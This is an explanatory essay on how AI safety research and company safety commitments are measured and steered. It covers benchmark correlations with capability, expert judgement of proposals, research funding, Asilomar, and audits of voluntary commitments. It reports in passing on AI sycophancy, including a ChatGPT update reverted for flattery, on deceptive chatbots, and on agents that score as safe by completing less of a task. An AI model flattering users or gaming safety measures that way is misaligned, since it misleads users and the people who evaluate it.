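A developer might cite its safety research as evidence that it helps people, and rising benchmark scores as evidence that the research works. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such scores measure safety or just general ability. The title is the authors' term for passing off ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

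The researchers first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce these results to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

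| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
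| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, which it was going to do anyway. This is the counterfactual problem again, and Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to claim credit only for improvements beyond what scaling would bring. A more truthful model is better for its users whatever made it truthful, but that doesn't show that the safety research was valuable.

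The results at the bottom of the table are more worrying. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so the same training run could improve one safety score and worsen another. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test with random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which act through tools instead of only answering questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. A program that labelled everything unsafe would get a headline score of 0.690, outscoring five of the 21 models with valid results.

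R-Judge's correlation with capability depended on how Wang and colleagues scored it. The correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how many safe records a model recognised. On the second measure, the small model Llama-3.1-8B came last of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. It came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. But AgentHarm gives a better safety score to a model that completes less of each task, so a model can appear safe because it lacks the ability to do the tasks.

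Wang and colleagues also found that a small sample can easily mislead. With seven models, AgentHarm scores seemed to fall as recognition of safe records rose, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues' weaker correlations deserve some of the same caution because they rest on 26 models.

### Counting goals and uses

The UN's Sustainable Development Goals give evaluators a list of benefits that no AI company wrote. Vinuesa and colleagues looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets under the 17 goals. They found that AI could help with 134 targets and hinder 59, so it could do both for at least 24.

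The ten researchers acted as their own panel of experts and accepted one published study as enough evidence of a link. When they gave less weight to weaker evidence, the share of targets that AI might help fell from 79% to 71%, and the share that it might hinder fell from 35% to 23%. They suspected that self-interest leads the AI field to publish good news more readily than bad. Each target also counts once, however large or small AI's effect on it would be, so the percentages don't mean that AI does more than twice as much good as harm.

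Many researchers have since kept describing what AI might do. Only 28 of the 112 papers in Nemkova and colleagues' survey reported any use or small test in the real world, and papers from after 2023 were no more or less likely to do so than earlier ones.

Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, looked for effects in 131 studies of AI that individuals choose to use, such as health apps and learning tools. The studies covered 342 uses, 306 of which people had already adopted. They contained no information about the effects of 221 uses, because they were mostly about something else, such as whether people accept the technology.

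The team scored the other uses from −3 to +3. The average was +1.14 for health, +1.44 for education and +1.13 for work and economic growth, but the education figure is based on nine uses and the work figure on eight. The average for peace, justice and institutions was −0.21, mainly because of misinformation and deceptive chatbots.

These averages are weak evidence. One researcher assigned the scores based on how each study described the effects, and the rest of the team then discussed them. The scale is lopsided, since +1 means "slightly" positive and −1 means "moderately" negative. The team searched for studies in March 2024, so the review offers little evidence about current systems.

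The score of +1.44 for education does not measure gains in learning. To measure those, researchers would have to give an AI tutor to a randomly chosen group of pupils, then test them and a group who didn't get it, all without the tutor and ideally some months later. For health, they would need to count illnesses and deaths as well as correct diagnoses. For work, they would need to follow the people who lost their jobs as well as those who became more productive. These studies are feasible, but each would cover only one tool in one setting.

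### Can experts recognise good research in advance?

The effects of research are hard to measure afterwards, but experts may be able to pick out valuable projects beforehand. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this for AI safety research in *TASTE* (August 2026). They had Claude write 135 research proposals, which ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

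At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. When a researcher still felt strongly confident about a judgment after the discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that experts agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. Because these are the clearest cases, agreement on the full range of applications a funder receives is probably closer to 53%.

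More careful reading would remove only part of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. However, a reader of *TASTE* calculated on LessWrong that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. Reviewers with a whole day might agree more often.

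Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the AI models that Baig and colleagues tested, choosing the experts' favourite in 60% of pairs. No other model did clearly better than chance. Models did worse when the two proposals answered the same question, partly because they gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

But a judgement that agrees with experts can still be wrong, and experts can change their opinion of an idea once someone carries it out. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI agents, comes a step closer to measuring results. Each agent read a new paper, proposed five experiments that needed few resources, and predicted how they would turn out. About three in five of the larger models' proposals met the study's standard. But when the agents chose the best of their own five, there was no evidence that their choice was better than the one they had written first. Even a perfect score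 would show only that an agent can find informative experiments, and an experiment can be informative about how to build something harmful.

### Outcomes, procedures and spending

Evaluators can measure what happened to people, what an organisation did or what it spent.

| Measure | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A randomised trial of an AI tutor | Whether the tool helped those pupils | Whether the programme behind it did more good than harm |
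| Process | A log of safety tests and their dates | Whether a developer did what it promised | Whether the tests would catch a real danger |
| Spending | Money or computing power set aside for safety | What a developer was willing to give up | Whether the money changed anything |

Process measures are the most useful for holding a developer to a commitment, because they can be checked quickly and don't depend on a counterfactual. If a company promises to test its models every three months, an auditor can find out in the fourth month whether it did. But the auditor needs access to the evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that outsiders are least able to reproduce safety claims where the consequences are greatest. A developer's report about itself, such as the annual account of its mission that OpenAI must now produce, has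 the same weakness unless someone else can check the data.

Spending is harder to fake, because the money is gone, but it is easy to mislabel. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work in grant applications, and that people tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. A developer could report spending a fifth of its computing power on safety and include work that makes its models follow instructions better, which its customers would have paid for anyway. Anthropic's $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on workers is easier to interpret, because a company that cared only about sales would have less reason to spend it, though we still can't tell from the amount whether any worker is better off.

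None of these measures is much help with a disaster that hasn't happened. But before a developer starts the work, it can publish its estimate of the disaster's probability and the reasoning behind it. A critic who believes the risk is 2% could then see why the developer believes it is 0.1%, and judge who has the better argument.

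## What can change the direction of AI research?

A published estimate of the danger is useful only while someone can still change the work. That timing is hard to achieve, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a 1980 book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

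Language models fit this pattern fairly well. In 2018 hardly anyone could have predicted their effects on schools or fraud, and by 2026 companies had built products, jobs and data centres around them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of hearings in the United States, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that early choices last because they become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". Lawmakers are also slow, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem".

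Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite it and rarely engage with the rest of his work, including those remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes, and prefer many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Societies that follow this advice don't have to foresee every harm, as long as they can still correct mistakes cheaply.

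By that standard, AI research is a mixed case. A company can withdraw a bad model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a ChatGPT update within days because the model had become too flattering. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers. Training frontier models also depends on a few enormous data centres, which is close to the arrangement Collingridge warned against.

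### Does competition decide?

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that anyone is steering AI research. If a developer spends heavily on something its customers don't want, it falls behind, and investors and staff move to a rival. Eventually the only developers left are those that followed the market. On this view, good intentions have little effect on what gets built, though they do affect which company builds it.

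Competition limits what one company can do alone, but companies compete for whatever buyers, investors and laws reward, and those rewards can change. Solar power was expensive and little used until governments, notably Germany's, guaranteed high prices for solar electricity. Manufacturers then competed to make cheaper panels, and the price of a panel fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. Norms can matter too. In 2018, protests by Google's staff helped push the company out of a military AI contract.

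Steering research is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how American biomedical scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set money aside for particular topics. They changed direction, but even a small shift took a substantial amount of money. If AI researchers are similar, a funder can influence what they work on, but a modest grant probably won't change the direction of a career. AI researchers may be harder to redirect than biomedical scientists, because companies can offer them far more money.

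### Speeding up the protective work

A funder who can't stop a dangerous technology might still change which technologies arrive first. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives a much older example, the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and also taught the likely victims how to defend their cities.

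*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends the approach in its title to governments and philanthropists who fund research. A protective technology may defend against a dangerous one, make it safer or replace it. In AI, a funder might pay for software that finds and repairs security flaws before attackers have models good enough to exploit them. Delaying the attackers' models by a year would have a similar effect, though it is unclear whether anyone could arrange that.

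Delay also carries risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares how much another year of safety research lowers the risk from AI with the risk that some other technology causes a catastrophe during that year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first extra year lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, each further year lowers it by half as much as the one before, and other technologies add 0.2 points of risk a year. The third year of delay would still reduce total risk, because it removes 0.25 points, but the fourth would increase it, because it removes only 0.125.

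*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) challenges the assumption that slowing down is safer at all. In its model, large organisations use the newest science for protection, while small ones, which may attack, get the same science T years later. If science grows at a rate g, the ratio of protective to offensive capability is

(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

where s and o are the shares of science that are useful for protection and attack. Faster growth raises the ratio because attackers are always using old science. With a ten-year lag and s equal to o, the ratio is 1.22 at 2% growth and 1.63 at 5%.

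AI could shorten the lag. If it gives small organisations immediate access to a fraction x of what they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio becomes

(s/o) ÷ [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T]

When x is one half, the same increase in growth raises the ratio only from 1.10 to 1.24, and when x is 1, the increase has no effect. The model is a useful reason not to treat slower science as automatically safer. But it assumes that the large organisations are the defenders, which is disputed by people who fear an accident at a frontier developer.

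A world that relies on protective technology alone also needs an effective defence against every weapon of mass destruction, because an attacker can exploit any gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this approach for that reason.

Even experts may struggle to tell which work is protective. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. The method makes models easier to direct, but it also helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. A funder in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as safety research. It is still unclear whether it was protective on balance, and I doubt anyone could have known beforehand.

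### Public grants

Governments can steer research by choosing which topics to fund and by asking applicants what good their work will do. Since 1997, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, has told reviewers to judge a proposal's "broader impacts" as well as its scientific merit, so an applicant who ignores them risks losing the grant.

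The criterion rewards applicants for promising benefits but doesn't require them to describe possible harms. They can satisfy it with activities that don't change the research, such as training students or visiting schools. Britain instead rewards results. In its 2021 assessment of universities, which determines a large share of their public research funding, a quarter of the score depended on effects outside academia. Universities selected their own examples and chose flattering ones. The research policy scholar Gemma Derrick and colleagues coined the word "grimpact" for the harmful effects that such assessments miss.

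The European Union made responsible innovation a theme running through Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Genus and Stirling argue that EU policy still tended to treat innovation as good in itself, and to start from existing technologies and look for problems they might solve. Under that approach, a funder worried about loneliness would ask how a chatbot could help before asking whether a chatbot was the right thing to fund.

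There is stronger evidence that funders can change research by choosing which topics to support. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and three other economists compared research areas that received more or less NIH money because of quirks in how the agency ranks applications, largely regardless of the areas' promise. They estimate that an extra $10 million in grants led companies to produce 2.7 more patents. Public money therefore changes what private firms do as well as universities, though a patent may be for something harmful.

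A government can also redirect research suddenly. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including some for research on misinformation, and it ended more than a thousand. Whoever holds office can therefore use public funding to change the direction of research, and many of the researchers affected in this case thought the change was harmful.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billion dollars

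Philanthropists can move faster than governments and fund work that has no buyer. In 2015, after publishing an open letter on beneficial AI, the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 research teams. This was one of the first grant programmes for AI safety, and it helped make the subject respectable in universities. Some of those teams would probably have done similar work anyway.

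The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported this as a pledge. The statement gives an amount and a date, so an observer could tell if the foundation fell short, but "expects" is weaker than "will", and a grant applicant couldn't sue over it.

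The Foundation seems to be keeping to the plan. In 2025 it gave only about $41 million, to more than 200 organisations, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its larger announcements since then add up to roughly $405 million:

| Programme | Amount announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Life sciences, initially Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
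| AI resilience | More than $130 million |
| Open datasets for health research | More than $125 million |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million |

The first two amounts come from *Resilience in the age of AI* by Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme and was still finalising its grants when he wrote. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced the datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 recipients of community grants. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. If approvals count towards its target, the Foundation reached it about four months early.

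Critics think the target was too low. Not For Private Gain calculates that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which it values at close to $200 billion, while American law would require a private foundation to spend 5%, or about $10 billion. *$1 billion is not enough* makes a similar complaint. The 5% rule doesn't apply, because the Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. There are also practical obstacles to spending that much: nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in shares it would have to sell, and a team that barely existed in March would struggle to spend $10 billion well. The criticism is more persuasive if one believes OpenAI's own forecasts. Not For Private Gain notes that Altman expected an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and a charity whose leaders believe that has little reason to save its money for later decades.

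Only part of the billion steers AI research. Grants for Alzheimer's disease fund the use of existing AI on a problem that matters to patients, but they don't affect how OpenAI or its rivals train their next model. The resilience programme comes closer to steering research because it includes independent testing and work on keeping models under human control. But it also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people, and Zaremba gives no figure for spending on model safety alone.

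Some of the OpenAI Foundation's spending might also replace money that OpenAI would have spent itself. Not For Private Gain raises this worry about RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The Foundation joined as a founding partner, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's grant saved the company money and did nothing extra for workers. Grants for independent testing pose a similar difficulty. Nearly all the Foundation's assets are OpenAI shares, so a grantee who finds a serious fault in ChatGPT could make its funder poorer.

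### How much money is on the other side?

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Their combined total was about $740 billion. Congress gave the National Science Foundation about $8.75 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, for all its fields of science.

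| Money | Amount | Time in which the four companies spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation grants, 2025 | $41 million | Half an hour |
| OpenAI Foundation plan, one year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 12 hours |
| NSF budget for all sciences, 2026 | $8.75 billion | Just over 4 days |

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the companies' money goes on data centres that serve customers, and some has nothing to do with AI. Comparing the Foundation's billion with OpenAI's revenue gives a smaller gap. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November, according to a headline carried with EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the Foundation's billion equals about a week of sales.

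Public and philanthropic funders can't outspend companies across the whole field, but they can make a difference in subjects where companies spend little. An extra $50 million that would barely increase a frontier developer's computing budget could pay many academics to check that developer's safety claims.

### Access to computing power

Those academics would need computers as well as salaries. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2023) found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. A university researcher without comparable machines tends to choose questions that a small model can answer, or to study a large model only as far as its owner allows, so whoever allocates computing time influences which questions get studied.

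In January 2024, the US government began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lends researchers computers and software from public agencies and companies. Its first call for proposals favoured safe and trustworthy AI. The pilot surely made some projects possible, but without comparing accepted and rejected applicants, we can't tell how far it changed what people studied. Managers inside companies also choose which research gets computing power. OpenAI, for example, once promised a fifth of its secured computing power to research on controlling superintelligence.

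Restrictions can also change the direction of research. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, and worked hard to get more from each one. The restrictions probably pushed its research towards efficiency, although every developer wants cheaper training. American officials hoped the restrictions would slow Chinese AI, but they may also have encouraged methods that make advanced models easier for everyone to build.

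### Ethics review before and after the work

Universities already review research for ethics, but their review boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study. Under American rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project that trains a surveillance system on existing photographs may therefore need no review.

Stanford University tried to fill this gap in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who applied to Stanford's AI institute for a grant had to describe the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. The institute first chose projects on merit. A panel of faculty from different disciplines then read the risk statements and, where it had concerns, discussed changes with the researchers. The institute released the money only after the researchers completed this process.

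Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, evaluated its first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The panel reviewed 41 proposals, and its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve people the project would affect, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project.

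The 58% is encouraging but imprecise. Only 26 people answered, so the true figure could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. They were also describing their own behaviour to colleagues who had just approved their grants. The panel eventually cleared every project, and the evaluation was too early to show whether the researchers kept their promises or whether anyone was safer as a result. Still, the panel could withhold money, and it intervened when changing a project meant rewriting a few pages, which is the stage in Collingridge's dilemma when change is easiest.

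In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", including possible harms. Researchers wrote these statements after they had finished the work. They could also write that a statement didn't apply to their paper, as some theorists did.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Authors wrote about privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Authors had little to gain from describing a serious danger in detail, and might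 reasonably have feared that a reviewer would hold it against the paper.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Since 2021, authors have instead filled in a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the paper discusses negative effects on society. They may answer "no" or "not applicable" and explain why. NeurIPS can enforce the requirement to fill in the checklist, because it now rejects papers that arrive without one, but it can't enforce the duty to think hard about harm, and it is hard to see how a conference could.

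### Asilomar, 1975

The strongest precedent for changing the direction of a whole field comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting.

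Nobody could enforce the pause, yet no university scientists are known to have violated it. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists were not to do the most dangerous experiments at all.

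The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to check experiments, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose federal funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost NIH funding and his post as head of his division. The NIH loosened the guidelines from 1978, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. Collingridge would presumably have approved, since the rules were easy to correct.

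The success was limited. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and around the same time the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to make them using genetic engineering. The guidelines were also voluntary for companies without federal grants. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council closed that gap in 1977 with a law that made the rules compulsory for everyone there.

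Commercial AI resembles the part of biology that the guidelines didn't cover. In 1974 most of the relevant American scientists worked at universities and depended on the NIH, so one agency could impose conditions on nearly all of them. There were no products to withdraw, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. A scientist who waited a few months lost some priority, but rivals had agreed to wait too. A frontier AI developer that paused for seven months would lose customers and investors to companies that hadn't agreed to pause, and no government could keep it from resuming by threatening to cancel a grant. To gain similar leverage over AI companies, governments would have to control something else the companies can't do without. Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate, because very few firms can make them and the United States already controls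 their export.

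## How often are voluntary promises kept?

Without that kind of leverage, governments have often asked AI companies for promises instead. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking a promise and appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

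For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 on each of the 16 companies, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

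OpenAI came first. It met 25 of the 30 indicators, and 25 ÷ 30 is 83%. Its five misses included the programme against insider threats and a proper account of its model's limitations. Apple came last with 4 out of 30, or 13%. The average was 52%, but it varied a great deal between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking or labelling AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
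| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The lowest score is worrying because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report that eleven companies scored zero, including Palantir, but their full table gives Palantir all three points. If the table is right, the average for this commitment would rise to 23% and the overall average to 53%.

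### What does 52% mean?

The companies may have kept some of the other 48% of their promises. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Some openness is evidently possible, though, since at least one company documented each of the three security measures.

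Other scores are probably too generous. A company that makes only text models has no sound or images to watermark, but it could still get all four watermarking points, worth 13 percentage points. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also used only what companies published about themselves, leaving out leaks and press reports.

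The vague wording of the commitments made them hard to score. Two researchers worked separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. About half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about 50% of the time. The researchers' agreement rate was roughly halfway between that and full agreement.

Every indicator counts equally, so a company scores as much for describing what its model can do as for having a programme against insider threats. All 16 companies did the former, which also helps them sell the model. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead changes the results only modestly, giving an average of 49%, with OpenAI on 85% and Apple on 11%.

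A bigger problem is that the study doesn't show that the promises caused the conduct. The search covered what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did six months before it signed. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare the signatories with companies that hadn't signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what the commitments required.

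A company can also keep a vague promise without achieving much. A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates their safety work, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that he thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded reports of ways to get a model to help with misuse. He also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for its rewards. OpenAI may have changed the scheme, or Wang and colleagues may have read the promise differently from Stein-Perlman, which its vague wording makes easy.

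### Twenty signatures in Seoul

The next large set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. Each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

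A promise to publish a document by a certain date is among the easiest to check. At the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the promise. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having failed, including all three Chinese signatories. Two of the eight could be judged less harshly, since METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

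So 60% of the signatories had done the easiest part. Fewer had done the hard part. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting its development in eight. Only six companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates. In other words, 20 companies had promised that they would neither develop nor deploy a model that was too dangerous, and six had published rules covering both. (The first four of those six have since weakened their pledges to pause.)

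In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much the 12 frameworks commit their companies to do. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria they adapted from older dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary answer, and "we may consider" earned less credit than "we will". The researchers then combined these scores into four area scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought more important. The four areas count equally.

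Anthropic, for instance, got the highest score, 34%, which is the average of its 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Anthropic's score of 34% measures how much its framework promises compared with what an established industry might offer, not how many of those promises it kept. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may ignore a good framework. Elon Musk's xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company with careful staff but a framework that promises little would score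 too low. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

### Grading conduct as well as paper

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of them answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing, harms to users and governance. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

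| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The Seoul commitments are only one of the 37 indicators, so these grades measure safety in general rather than whether companies keep their promises. But the institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because some leaders' reassuring words don't match how their companies behave in business and politics.

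The letter grades look more precise than the method can support. OpenAI fell from C+ to C since the previous edition, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. The institute also campaigns, in addition to grading companies. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering its questionnaire, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised.

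Even so, three groups using quite different methods all put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two. They disagree more about the other companies. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' assessment but well below it in the institute's. The top two placings are therefore more believable than any single score, although all three methods favour companies that publish a lot about themselves, as these two do.

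### Chemical companies and chief executives

AI companies' promises are too recent to show what signing does over a decade, but the chemical industry provides an older example. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. Companies had to take part to stay in the association, but for years it required no outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

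*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) examined the results using government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. It compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. It found that companies that polluted more were more likely to be members, and that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members.

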